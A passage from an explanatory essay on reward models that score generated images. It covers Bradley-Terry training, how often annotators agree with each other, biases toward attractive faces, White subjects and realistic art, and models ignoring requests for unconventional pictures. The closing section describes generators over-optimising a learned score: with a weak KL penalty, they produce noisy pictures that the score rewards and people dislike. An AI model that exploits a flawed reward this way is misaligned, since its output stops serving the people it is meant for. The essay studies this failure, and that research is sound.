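If r(a) is 1.2 and r(b) is 0.4, the predicted probability that people prefer a is 0.69. The training loss is −ln P for the picture they chose, which is 0.37 if they chose a and 1.17 if they chose b. Suppose they chose a. Training then adjusts the model to reduce the loss by moving the scores further apart. At 1.4 and 0.3, the probability is 0.75 and the loss is 0.29. HPSv3 was trained this way on about 1.5 million pairs. Unlike training a linear readout, this also changed the features, because it adjusted every weight in the vision-language model.

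The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged, so a score of 8 means nothing without another score to compare it with. Having one score per picture also limits what the model can represent. If half of the annotators love picture a and dislike picture b, and the other half feel the opposite, the model fits their choices best by giving both pictures the same score, as it would for two pictures that nobody cares about. Collecting more choices would not help, because the formula has no term for who is choosing.

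HPSv3 predicts a range for each score instead of a single number, which makes mistaken or uncertain labels less harmful. On its own test set, this raised accuracy only from 76.3% to 76.9%. The choice of general model mattered much more. Accuracy was 63.5% with CLIP in place of Qwen2-VL-7B, and 66.3% with a smaller Qwen model.

### From photo contests to generated pictures

Earlier models were trained on ratings of single pictures. AVA, a 2012 collection, contains about 250,000 photographs with scores from a photo contest website. The LAION aesthetic predictor of 2022 is a small network that takes CLIP's features as input and scores a picture without using a prompt.

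In 2023, researchers began training models on choices between generated pictures. ImageReward's dataset has 137,000 pairs judged by annotators, PickScore's has 584,000 choices by users of image generators, and HPSv2's has 798,000 choices by annotators. All three models are adapted from CLIP or a similar network, BLIP. For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues collected 1.17 million comparisons, which include real photographs and pictures from newer generators.

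Ma and colleagues tested these models on four sets of pairs, and measured accuracy in the same way as the music studies, so guessing would give 50%:

| Model | HPSv3's test set | HPSv2's test set | PickScore's test set | ImageReward's test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with no training on preferences | 48.6% | 65.1% | 60.8% | 57.1% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 59.9% | 76.8% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
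| ImageReward | 58.6% | 74.0% | 61.1% | 65.1% |
| PickScore | 65.6% | 79.8% | 70.5% | 61.6% |
| HPSv2 | 65.3% | 83.3% | 63.8% | 65.7% |
| HPSv3 | 76.9% | 85.4% | 72.8% | 66.8% |

A reward model's accuracy can depend heavily on the test set. HPSv3 correctly predicts people's preferences for 85.4% of the pairs in one test set and 66.8% in another, although its training data included pairs from both collections. On ImageReward's test set, it scores less than two points higher than ImageReward, even though it is built on a much better general model and was trained on about ten times as many pairs. One likely reason is that people disagree about many of the test pairs, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher.

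### General models as judges, and how often people agree

Developers now also ask general models to judge pictures without training them on preferences. These judges have improved quickly. *Think Before You Score* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro matched 66.2% of human choices on the GenAI-Bench benchmark and Gemini 3 Pro matched 73.1%. Specialised training still helps on data similar to the training set. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash scored 65.6% on HPSv3's test set, well below HPSv3 itself.

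Whether 73% is good depends on how often people agree with each other. For edited videos with sound, *AVENUE* (2026) reports that its main judge, Qwen3-Omni, agreed with individual people on 67.0% of pairs, while people agreed with each other on 71.1%.

*PixelBench* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison for pixel art, in which the artist chooses the colour of every small square. Ten people with professional art backgrounds ranked 12 works for each of 100 tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored each work from 0 to 100 without seeing the others. The researchers left out one person at a time and compared both that person's judgments and GPT-6 Astra's with the average ranking of the other nine.

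Agreement was measured with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. If there are few ties, (1 + τ)/2 gives the share in the same order. The judge's τ was 0.554 and the average person's was 0.578, so both ordered nearly four pairs in five as the other nine people did. The judge scored higher than three of the ten people. Under the same instructions, Claude Opus 5 scored higher than one of them, and the smaller DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored lower than all ten.

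| What people judged | Model | Model's agreement with people | People's agreement with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited videos, compared with one other person (*AVENUE*) | Qwen3-Omni | 67.0% | 71.1% |
| Edited videos, compared with the rest of the group (*AVENUE*) | Qwen3-Omni | 72.5% | 79.2% |
| Pixel art, compared with nine other people (Hong and colleagues) | GPT-6 Astra | About 78% | About 79% |

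This is strong evidence that a general model's judgments of pixel art can predict other people's views about as well as one trained person's can. The raters also considered how well each work followed the instructions, so the test didn't measure taste alone. Most of the raters saw a reference picture for each task, as did the model, which may have made their rankings more similar.

People's agreement with each other is also not the highest score a model could reach. Suppose 80% of people prefer a in every pair. Two random people then agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, but a model that always picks a agrees with a random person 80% of the time. More generally, if two people agree on a share A of the pairs, the best possible model would match one person's choices at a rate between

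A and (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

The ceiling is at the lower end of its range if people are unanimous about some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and at the upper end if every pair is equally contested. For the edited videos, A is 0.711, so the ceiling is between 71% and 82%, and Qwen3-Omni's 67% is below that whole range. For AI music, agreement is about 75%, so the ceiling is between 75% and 85%. The music model that matched 78.2% of choices may therefore be close to the ceiling or about seven points below it.

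*NegT2IBench* (2026), which tests whether image generators omit what they are told to omit, likewise treats human agreement as a conservative reference. It compares each annotator with the other two, but compares models with the majority of all three, which is a steadier target. A model can therefore beat the human score without being more reliable than a person.

Agreement is also much higher when researchers rank whole generators instead of single pictures, because averaging removes most of the noise. In the pixel art study, the judge's ranking of the 12 AI systems correlated with the human ranking at 0.958. HPSv3's ranking of image generators correlated with people's at 0.94. A reward model can therefore predict well which generator most people would prefer and still be wrong about nearly a quarter of individual pairs.

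### Choosing the annotators and the pairs

For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues had 20 professional artists judge 600 pairs, then accepted only annotators who matched the artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn from that set. Someone clicking at random would pass less than 1% of the time. But the test also excludes many people whose tastes differ from the artists'. Someone who agrees with the artists on 90% of such pairs has a 96% chance of passing, compared with 24% for someone who agrees on 70%.

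The artists reached only 80% "convergence". If that means a typical artist agreed with the consensus on 80% of the pairs, more than a third of such artists would fail the test.

Of the newly annotated pairs, Ma and colleagues then trained only on those with a confidence above 95%. This confidence can differ from the share of annotators who agreed. In one example, it was 0.98 when eight of nine agreed. They also trained a separate model on pairs they had selected by hand, and used it to choose which of HPSv2's older pairs to keep. For the real photographs, they took the top 10% in each category as scored by an aesthetic predictor they had trained on 20,000 pictures. Models therefore helped select the human judgments and photographs used to train HPSv3.

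These choices are reasonable because careless clicks teach a model nothing useful, and a small error rate matters when nobody can check a million labels by hand. But Guo and colleagues criticise this kind of filtering for discarding differences in taste, and they add that 89% of HPSv3's annotators were between 18 and 40. The filter keeps the pairs for which shared taste gives a clear answer, so a model trained on them learns what these annotators agree on and has little chance to learn how often people disagree.

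Filtering also raises reported accuracy if researchers apply it to the test pairs. Suppose a model agrees with people on 95% of the pairs with an obvious winner and 55% of the close ones. If a test contains equal numbers of each, the model scores 75%. If the researchers remove the close pairs, it scores 95%, although the model and people's tastes are unchanged.

Real tests show the same effect on a smaller scale. *RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its larger model for generated pictures scored 74.1% on GenAI-Bench and 84.5% on a version limited to pairs on which experts were unanimous. In *Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026), a judge matched a single annotator's choices 74.8% of the time, and 82.4% of the time on pairs where two annotators agreed, though there were only 74 such pairs. The HPSv3 dataset has a stated agreement threshold of 90%. If its test pairs met that threshold,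 the model's 76.9% overstates how often it would match someone's choice between two ordinary pictures.

Other teams change the labels in different ways:

- For *EditScore* (2025), a model that scores edited pictures, two annotators discussed each case. This raised measured agreement, but some of the gain may have come from one person giving way to the other.
- For *Z-Reward* (2026), researchers dropped the highest and lowest scores for each picture before combining the rest. An unusual taste that only one annotator held would disappear.
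- Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BeautyGRPO*, had three AI models assess 10,000 pairs of retouched faces before people checked the assessments. People who see a model's answer first may be inclined to accept it, which would make the models look more accurate than they are.

### Scores that come with reasons

A single score gives no hint of why one picture beat another. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *VisionReward*, tried to fix this by breaking preference into 61 yes-or-no questions about things such as lighting, colour and detail. Annotators answered about 3 million of these questions for 48,000 images, with a guide that gave more than ten examples for each judgment. The researchers trained a vision-language model, CogVLM2, to answer the same questions. The score is then a weighted sum:

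R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆₁x₆₁

Each x is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The researchers found the weights by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to 44,000 pairs that people had compared. The result is much like a linear readout, except that people can understand every feature.

The annotators' answers were consistent 89% of the time, which doesn't mean they agreed that often about which picture was better. The students who looked at abstract paintings agreed on whether a work looked warm but not on whether they liked it.

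VisionReward matched 81.7% of people's choices in HPSv2's test set but only 59.5% on 500 new pairs, after the researchers removed ties. HPSv2 fell from 83.3% to 55.6%. All the new pictures came from one generator, so the two pictures in a pair were probably closer in quality. Telling a good generator's picture from a bad one's is easier than predicting which of two similar pictures someone will like, but the second task is closer to what "taste" usually means.

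Kan and colleagues built a model that writes its own questions for each prompt and decides how much each one matters. For example, it might give prompt-matching a weight of 0.5, composition 0.3 and colour 0.2. If picture A scores 3, 4 and 2 on these, and picture B scores 4, 2 and 2, A wins by 3.1 to 3.0. B would win if prompt-matching had slightly more weight.

These reasons are easy to read but are weak evidence of why people preferred a picture. To create training examples, Kan and colleagues showed Gemini 3.1 Pro which picture people had chosen and had it write criteria and scores to match. They discarded any example whose scores favoured the other picture. The model trained on these examples therefore learned from justifications written after the choice was known, much like the explanations the people gave for choosing a face they had actually rejected.

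### Judging how to crop a photograph

Cropping is a useful test because every candidate comes from the same photograph, so a model can't succeed by recognising that one picture came from a better generator. *CropReward* (Sheng, Pan and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,019 photographs, each in 15 versions: the original and crops from 14 AI models. Each photograph therefore has 105 possible pairs, or 106,995 across the benchmark. Twenty graduate students who specialised in image aesthetics and composition labelled the pairs, with ties allowed.

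Five AI models also judged each pair, but the students never saw their votes. The researchers used the votes only to decide how many students should judge a pair: two if the models were unanimous, and up to six if they were divided. To include ties, the researchers used an extended version of the Bradley–Terry model. For two crops with scores u₁ and u₂,

P(crop 1 preferred) = e^u₁ / Z

P(tie) = 2ν · e^((u₁ + u₂)/2) / Z

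where Z = e^u₁ + e^u₂ + 2ν · e^((u₁ + u₂)/2) and ν sets how common ties are. With ν = 0.25 and scores of 2 and 0, crop 1 wins 76% of the time, crop 2 wins 10%, and 14% are ties. The researchers fixed the original photograph's score at zero, so a crop with a negative score is worse than no crop at all.

Existing reward models did only a little better than chance. HPSv3 was right about 55.5% of the pairs from general photographs and 58.6% of those from portraits, and ImageReward did about as well. For comparison, an aesthetic model whose scores had almost no correlation with people's preferences got 49% of the pairs right. A crude measure did much better. Three experts drew the crop they would choose, and measuring how much each candidate overlapped with theirs gave the right answer for 71% of general pairs and 72% of portrait pairs.

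After training on these comparisons, CropReward reached 76.1% and 77.7% accuracy on the two kinds of photograph. It did better than HPSv3 partly because it receives the original photograph as well as the crop. Without the original, its accuracy fell to about 71% on both kinds, still far above HPSv3. HPSv3 therefore did poorly mostly because its ability to compare whole pictures did not extend to comparing slightly different views of one scene. How close 77% is to the highest achievable accuracy depends on how often a second group of students would give the same labels, and some labels came from only two students.

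CropReward also did well on crops from another collection, judging 82.2% of pairs correctly, compared with 77.5% for a model trained on that collection. So some of what it learned carries over to new photographs, at least within the same narrow task. General models were also good at making crops. On average, people preferred crops by GPT-5.5, which had no special training for the task, to those by ten specialised cropping models.

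### Whether the models can see what they are judging

A reward model has to count correctly to judge whether a picture shows the four boats someone asked for. Su, Wang and colleagues tested this ability in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (November 2026) by reversing the usual comparison. They gave a reward model one picture with two descriptions, one right and one wrong, and checked which got the higher score. Because the picture was the same, its beauty couldn't affect which description scored higher.

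| Model | Who is doing what to whom | Where things are | How many things there are |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 56.8% | 52.0% | 55.6% |
| PickScore | 54.6% | 50.6% | 52.8% |
| HPSv2 | 54.2% | 50.0% | 56.2% |
| HPSv3 | 66.9% | 85.9% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with no training on preferences | 83.4% | 97.0% | 70.5% |

The older reward models scored close to chance on all three tests. HPSv3 did better, but worse than a general model of the same size. Su and colleagues conclude that training on preferences had damaged HPSv3's visual understanding. They treat Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the model HPSv3 started from, but Ma and colleagues name the earlier Qwen2-VL-7B, so the comparison isn't a clean before-and-after test. However, Su and colleagues also trained a smaller model on preferences, and it lost some of its visual understanding too. Changing fewer of its weights reduced the loss only slightly.

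They explain the loss by splitting a picture's score into its average across all prompts, which measures its general appeal, and how much better or worse it does with a particular prompt. When a model compares two pictures for the same prompt, it can often pick the winner from general appeal alone, without needing to check the details. When it scores one picture with two prompts, general appeal is the same for both, so the scores differ only in how well the picture matches each prompt.

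Su and colleagues therefore mixed about 37,000 pairs of descriptions into roughly 120,000 ordinary preference pairs. The resulting model predicted 66.3% of the choices in ImageReward's test set, about the same as HPSv3, but it kept much more of its visual understanding than HPSv3 did. The similar accuracy means that a model can match human choices about as often whether or not it can identify who is doing what in a picture, so a good score on such a test is poor evidence that it judges pictures the way people do.

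General judges, by contrast, seem worse at judging visual quality than at judging whether an edit followed instructions. In *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026), a benchmark for edited pictures, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.83 on instruction following but only 0.45 on visual quality. People may agree less about visual quality, so some of this gap may come from disagreement in the labels rather than from the model.

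## Where reward models depart from human judgment

A reward model may score the wrong picture higher because it copies a prejudice of its annotators, applies an average taste to someone who asked for something else, or misreads what the picture shows. Only some of these mistakes are evidence that taste is hard to learn. If annotators favour pretty faces and the model does too, the model has learned their judgments well, and the mistake was to treat those judgments as a measure of picture quality.

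### Asking for an ugly picture

Guo and colleagues tested what reward models do when someone asks for a picture that most people would dislike. They took 300 ordinary captions from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and twelve of the properties that VisionReward scores, such as lighting, colour and detail. For each caption, they picked two to four properties at random. Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model, then rewrote the caption to ask for a bad version of each, based on the descriptions of bad pictures in VisionReward's guide for annotators. For example, a request for a kitchen might become a request for a dim, smudged one.

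Image generators made one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten caption. The reward models scored both pictures against the rewritten caption, so the right answer was whichever picture fitted it better. Qwen3-VL, which had also rewritten the captions, decided which picture that was, and the researchers dropped ties. Using one model for both tasks is a reason for caution, but its answers agreed well with those of human checkers, with a weighted kappa of 0.80 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). GPT-5 made the same choice as Qwen3-VL for 85% of the pairs, even though the researchers counted GPT-5's ties as choices of the conventional picture.

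| Model | Trained on human preferences? | Chose the better match |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-L | No | 96.5% |
| CLIP-L | No | 91.3% |
| PickScore | Yes | 85.1% |
| HPS, first version | Yes | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | Yes | 76.2% |
| MPS | Yes | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | Yes | 38.1% |

The reward model HPSv3 did worse than chance at picking the picture the user had asked for. When one request called for a noisy, badly lit picture, it gave 11.56 to the conventional picture and 0.17 to the one that fitted the request. HPSv3 evidently distinguishes the two, but it tends to score the requested picture lower.

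The test is somewhat too easy for BLIP and CLIP. The published figures imply that the unconventional, uglier picture was the right answer in roughly nine pairs out of ten, or more, so a rule that always picked it would have done about as well as CLIP. These accuracies also don't show how often BLIP would pick an ugly picture when nobody asked for one.

The right answer was also the picture that best fitted the request, which may not be the one people prefer. HPSv3 was trained on the choices of annotators who weighed beauty against fit. Shown a murky kitchen next to a sunny one, some might have chosen the sunny one whatever the caption said. So HPSv3 clearly departs from the user's request, but it may still predict its annotators' choices correctly.

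Reward models also give famous paintings low scores. HPSv3 gave Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while ordinary pictures from Google's generator Nano Banana averaged 12.1 with a standard deviation of 3.0. *The Scream* was therefore about 2.3 standard deviations below their average. Guo and colleagues also scored about 10,000 artworks from LAPIS, which got significantly lower scores than generated pictures. Some reward models scored the artworks below the output of early generators such as DALL-E mini.

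Most reward models learned from generated pictures and photographs, so they have to extrapolate when scoring a painting. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that low scores will discourage generators from producing these styles whatever the cause. In a separate test, they found that reward models also penalise negative emotions to different degrees, and that HPSv3 has the strongest bias. Reward models may therefore discourage generators from producing a grieving face on request, just as they may with a murky kitchen.

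### Generators that won't make it

Guo and colleagues also tested generators that developers had trained to satisfy human preferences. They used HPSv3 to score one picture made from the original caption and one made from the rewritten caption, both against the original caption, and measured how far the score fell. A large fall means the generator did make a less conventionally attractive picture.

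| Generator | Training | Fall in HPSv3 score |
|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | Starting point for comparison | 3.2 |
| DanceFlux | Flux, trained on preferences | 1.1 |
| Flux Krea | Flux, trained on preferences | 4.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Starting point for comparison | 5.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore | Trained to raise PickScore's score | 2.8 |
| Nano Banana | Commercial model | 9.4 |

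DanceFlux did worst at following the rewritten captions. About 64% of the time, the picture it made from the rewritten caption fitted that caption no better than the picture it had made from the original. But preference training doesn't have to make a generator ignore unusual requests, since Flux Krea, which also had preference training, did better than the other Flux models. Guo and colleagues suggest that its developers trained it less heavily on preferences, or towards a less general taste.

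### Attractive faces and good pictures

The people who supply the judgments may answer a different question from the one they were asked. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) had 47 people rank sets of four faces. Half of the faces were real photographs, but the participants believed that all of them were AI-generated. Some participants ranked the pictures by "image fidelity/quality" and others by their own aesthetic preference. They then rated how attractive each face was, from 0 to 100.

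For the main test, the researchers compared only the two real photographs in each set, which they assumed were about equally well made. People tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when told to judge fidelity (p = 0.0018). The tendency was stronger among those who judged by aesthetic preference (p = 0.028). However, participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so they may have given higher ratings to the faces they had ranked first to be consistent.

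This habit could distort the public leaderboards that rank image generators by visitors' choices. Many of them use Elo ratings, which come from chess. A lead of d points corresponds to an expected share of wins of

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Mannering and colleagues turned their participants' rankings into simulated contests and averaged 10,000 runs. When they matched the more attractive generated faces against the less attractive real ones, the generated faces finished about 124 points ahead, equivalent to winning 67% of the time. The lead was still 117 points among participants judging fidelity. When they matched the more attractive real faces against the less attractive generated ones, the real faces led by only 12 points, equivalent to winning 52% of the time.

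The difference in average attractiveness was 34 points in the first contest and 10 in the second, which may explain much of the difference between the leads. Mannering and colleagues say the simulation is evidence of a vulnerability but doesn't measure how distorted any existing leaderboard is.

They then looked for the same bias in reward models. They used an editing program to strengthen or weaken 40 attributes, such as chubbiness, bushy eyebrows and attractiveness, one at a time in 100 photographs. Editing each attribute at four strengths produced 16,000 pictures. The table shows how closely the strength of the "attractive" edit correlated with each model's score when the caption was just "a photo of a face".

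| Reward model | Correlation with "attractive" | Place among the 40 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 1st |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 1st |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 1st |
| MPS | 0.49 | 1st |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 4th |

For CLIP and the LAION aesthetic predictor, attractiveness was not among the top five attributes. Several of these reward models started from CLIP, so they probably picked up the bias toward attractiveness from people's choices. ImageReward fits this explanation, because its annotators' instructions put the least emphasis on personal taste. Its correlation with attractiveness disappeared when each picture had a detailed caption.

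The editing program may have changed more than attractiveness, so the researchers also checked real photographs. HPSv3's scores correlated with people's attractiveness labels at 0.35 in each of two collections. That is a clear bias, but attractiveness accounts for only about 12% of the variance in these scores, compared with about 27% for the edited pictures, where the correlation was 0.52.

The bias can also override a request. Mannering and colleagues asked the image generator PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face" and then adjusted its random starting point to raise HPSv2.1's score. The faces' average attractiveness, estimated on a scale from 0 to 1 by a network trained on human labels, rose from 0.15 to 0.87. HPSv2.1's score is supposed to reflect how well a picture matches the request, but it rose as the pictures matched the request less.

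Much of the bias in the scores is easy to remove. The researchers estimated each face's attractiveness, A, and adjusted the reward model's score, S, with two fitted numbers:

adjusted score = S + b₀A + b₁

The adjustment cut the correlation between HPSv3's scores and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09 for faces generated by Stable Diffusion 3.5. The researchers fitted the adjustment to 1,000 pictures and tested it on 9,000 others. They did not test how well the adjusted scores predict people's choices. If people favour attractive faces, the adjusted scores might predict those choices slightly less well, even if they measure picture quality better.

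### Whose judgments the models copy

Reward models' scores also vary with the race and gender of the person pictured. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) scored sets of pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. ImageReward and HPS generally gave the highest scores to pictures of White people. After the researchers used either model to improve generated pictures, a classifier labelled the person as White in more than 80% of the pictures of Black people.

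Some of this bias comes from human choices. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) found gender and ethnic biases in datasets of human preferences and tested how they carry over into the reward models trained on them. But CLIP, which had no preference training, generally ranked pictures of Black people last in tests by Abdel Magid and colleagues. So removing bias from the annotators' choices might not be enough, because the underlying general model may already be biased.

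The LAION aesthetic predictor copied the taste of a much narrower group. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues traced its development in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*. Christoph Schuhmann, the founder of the non-profit LAION, built it alone and chose its design and training data mix partly by his own taste. About 60% of the training pictures came from an English-language photo contest website, where each had about 200 votes. Another 34% were AI-generated. Most of these had a rating from only one person, and 50 volunteers supplied 87% of the ratings. The other 6% were logos, which 18 volunteers had rated.

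The contest votes also differed from the volunteers' ratings because voters judged how good a photograph was for a theme, such as skyscapes, while the volunteers rated pictures without a theme. The contest data recorded how much voters disagreed, and the photographs that divided them tended to be unconventional. The predictor learned only from the average scores, which don't show this disagreement.

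Taylor and colleagues then applied the predictor to 249,351 pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more, the usual threshold for high quality. They included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints, but nothing from the museum's African, Egyptian, Islamic, or Greek and Roman collections. In WikiArt, a collection of mostly modern Western art, 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, who painted realistic street scenes, scored at least 6.5, compared with one of Picasso's 762 works and none of Dalí's 479. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings scored 6 or more.

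The scores clearly favour realistic pictures of landscapes, cities and people. They are weaker evidence of a preference for Western art, because pictures of objects score low wherever the objects come from. Only one of the museum's 37,709 pictures of European sculpture and decorative arts scored 6.5 or higher. The audit didn't ask people to rate the same works. Many people might also choose a Hokusai print over a photograph of an Egyptian pot, in which case the predictor would be copying a common taste as well as its raters' habits.

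The predictor also scored about 1.2 billion pictures from the web. Among those that scored at least 6.5, captions that mention women were more common than expected by chance, while captions that mention men or LGBTQ+ people were less common. In the edited faces, attractiveness was not among the strongest influences on the predictor's scores. The two results are compatible because the web pictures also differed in clothing, pose, setting and photographic style.

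General models also match some people's tastes better than others'. *AesBiasBench* (Li, Po and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on photographs from the PARA dataset. When the models judged overall appeal without being told whose taste to match, 17 came closest to women's ratings, 17 to those of people aged 22 to 25, and 17 to those of people with a university education. If these groups supplied the most raters in PARA, their average ratings would be the least noisy and so the easiest to match, which could partly explain the result.

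Telling a model who is asking does not reliably help. When the models judged the emotion a picture evokes, 17 matched women's answers more closely by default, but 17 matched men's more closely once the request stated a gender. The larger models changed their answers less from one group to another, which may be fairer but could also mean they miss real differences in taste.

### Judges that overlook the picture

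Some errors have little to do with taste. General models that judge written answers about pictures may reward an answer that sounds good without checking it against the picture. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports overall error rates above 20% for existing judges. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) traces part of the problem to a preference for informative answers, even when the picture doesn't support them. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tests, among other things, whether adding an unnecessary picture to a written question changes a model's verdict.

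These benchmarks mostly test for correct answers rather than beauty, but they matter for taste because the newest judges often write reasons before they give a score. If a judge writes that a picture has "balanced composition" without using the picture, that reason is no evidence of what someone would like about it.

### Sorting the errors by cause

The same wrong choice can have several causes, so the table gives the clearest example of each.

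| Cause | Clearest example | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| The model faithfully copies a human bias | Higher scores for attractive faces | The choice of annotators and of the question they answered |
| The model applies an average to an individual request | HPSv3's preference for the conventional picture when someone asked for a murky one | The objective |
| Preference training suppresses information that the base model had | HPSv2.1 was right 56.5% of the time, and CLIP 91.3% | The objective and the training method |
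| The model fails to perceive the picture | Older reward models were right only about half the time about where things are | Learnability, at least for those models |

If anything, the face results support the idea that AI can learn aesthetic judgment. People who tried to judge fidelity still favoured attractive faces, probably without meaning to. The annotators whose choices trained the reward models were not labelling attractiveness either, but four models learned the evaluators' unstated preference for attractive faces from choices between whole pictures.

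Guo and colleagues likewise attribute their results to a wrong objective rather than a technical failure, since the models do what their developers trained them to do. These errors are weak evidence about whether a model could learn one person's unusual taste, because the models received no information about the person except the request, and their training did little to make them follow it when it conflicted with the majority's taste.

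The evidence that preference training suppressed information is good but indirect. HPSv2.1 started from a model of the same family as CLIP-L, so its base model could probably have identified the better match far more often than HPSv2.1 did. Preference training may have erased the relevant features or only given them too little weight. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these possibilities, but a linear readout of HPSv2.1's features, fitted to predict which picture matches the request, could help. Guo and colleagues did not test HPSv3's base model, which is different, so their comparison of HPSv3 with BLIP can't establish what HPSv3's training suppressed.

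Failures to perceive are the only errors in the table that count directly against learnability, and they vary widely between models. The general model that Su and colleagues tested was nearly always right about where things are, so a model can learn to identify position even though the older reward models had not.

The LAION predictor's low scores for museum objects are harder to explain. The predictor may have copied its raters' dislike of such objects, or it may never have learned what they would think of an Egyptian pot. The second would be a failure of extrapolation, which would support Manheim. Researchers could test this by asking similar raters to score a sample of the museum's pictures.

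### Is pleasing most people a reasonable default?

Guo and colleagues respond to the objection that the pictures they asked for are technically bad and that a default which pleases most people is practical. They reply that only clarity, among their twelve properties, could count as technical. They consider the others, such as brightness, realism and emotion, to be artistic choices, and note that even blur can suggest movement. They compare a generator that can't be made to produce a blurry picture to photo-editing software that doesn't let users blur anything.

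They also argue that developers can keep users safe without aesthetic training. A picture of decay or grief may be unpleasant without harming anyone, so a developer can block dangerous pictures and still allow bleak ones.

Defaulting to a popular style makes sense when a request is vague, but the rewritten captions described the style in detail, so that reasoning does not justify HPSv3's choices. The best defence of HPSv3 is that few people ask for ugly pictures, so a reward model that misjudges those pictures may still improve most users' results. It is fair to put most users first, but the minority still has no reason to accept a model that ignores instructions it could have followed.

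One remedy is to score a picture's beauty separately from how well it follows the request. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model trained on about 5 million votes comparing pictures from more than 100 generators. The model's developers acknowledge that it does not explicitly check whether a picture follows the request, so they add one score for including what the user asked for and another that penalises unwanted additions.

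Someone still has to decide how much weight to give each score. Suppose the conventional picture scores 2 points higher on beauty and the requested one scores 1 point higher on following the request. The requested picture wins only if following the request counts more than twice as much as beauty. Collecting more votes can make the beauty score more accurate, but it can't determine how often beauty should override a request.

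Taylor and colleagues would give up the single measure of beauty. They suggest calling the LAION predictor's score a measure of photorealism, which is closer to what it measures, and letting people choose how much photorealism they want. This would suit an artist who knows what to ask for, but it would help less with a casual request for "a nice picture", because the system would still need to guess what the person finds nice.

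Any default based on today's ratings also reflects today's taste. *We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment* argues that a reward model fitted to Parisian taste in the 1860s would have scored Manet's *Olympia* below the average academic painting. That score would have matched Parisian opinion at the time but not the admiration the painting later received. But most of the paintings that Parisians disliked in the 1860s did not become masterpieces, so a developer can't find future masterpieces by reversing the scores.

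## What happens when images are optimised for a learned taste

A test of paired pictures covers only pictures that already exist. When engineers train an image generator to raise a reward model's score, the generator can start producing pictures unlike any the annotators judged. Manheim expects a learned taste to fail on such pictures. Experiments with image generators give some idea of how soon this failure occurs and what it looks like.

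### How a generator learns from a score

Most of these generators start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture appears. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, describe a training method that several later studies use. The generator makes a group of pictures for one prompt, each from different noise, and the reward model gives each picture a score R. Each picture then gets an "advantage":

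A = (R − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Training adjusts the generator so that steps leading to pictures with a positive advantage become more likely and steps leading to pictures with a negative advantage become less likely. A cap limits the size of each adjustment. The generator then makes new pictures and the cycle repeats, often for hundreds or thousands of rounds, without a person looking at the pictures.

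The score alone is a risky target, so engineers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original generator. Su and colleagues give the usual objective, which is to maximise

average score − β · KL(new generator ‖ original generator)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(p_new/p_original) over the pictures that the new generator makes. It is zero if the new generator is as likely to make each picture as the original is. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original.

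He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use a known solution to this problem to explain how errors in the score spread. The ideal new generator makes each picture x with probability

p_new(x) = p_original(x) · e^(R(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a generator makes garish pictures 1% of the time and ordinary ones 99% of the time. People like the ordinary ones better, but the reward model mistakenly scores the garish ones 1 point higher. The outcome depends heavily on β:

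| β | Share of garish pictures after training | Drift (KL) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 2.09 |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 4.56 |

The reward model makes the same mistake in all three rows. As the penalty weakens, the mistake goes from hardly noticeable to dominating the generator's output. Testing the reward model on the original generator's pictures might also miss the mistake, because it affects only one in a hundred of them.

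### Where the score and people's preferences separate

Shekhar and Zhang (2025), in *ROCM*, plotted human preference next to the preference predicted by a learned reward model. They trained a fast image generator with penalties of different strengths, for 10,000 iterations each. Under a strong penalty, human preference for the new pictures was close to the prediction. As the penalty weakened, both rose, but the prediction rose faster. Human preference peaked at a penalty strength of β = 10⁻⁴. Under still weaker penalties, the pictures were noisy and human preference fell, while the prediction kept rising.

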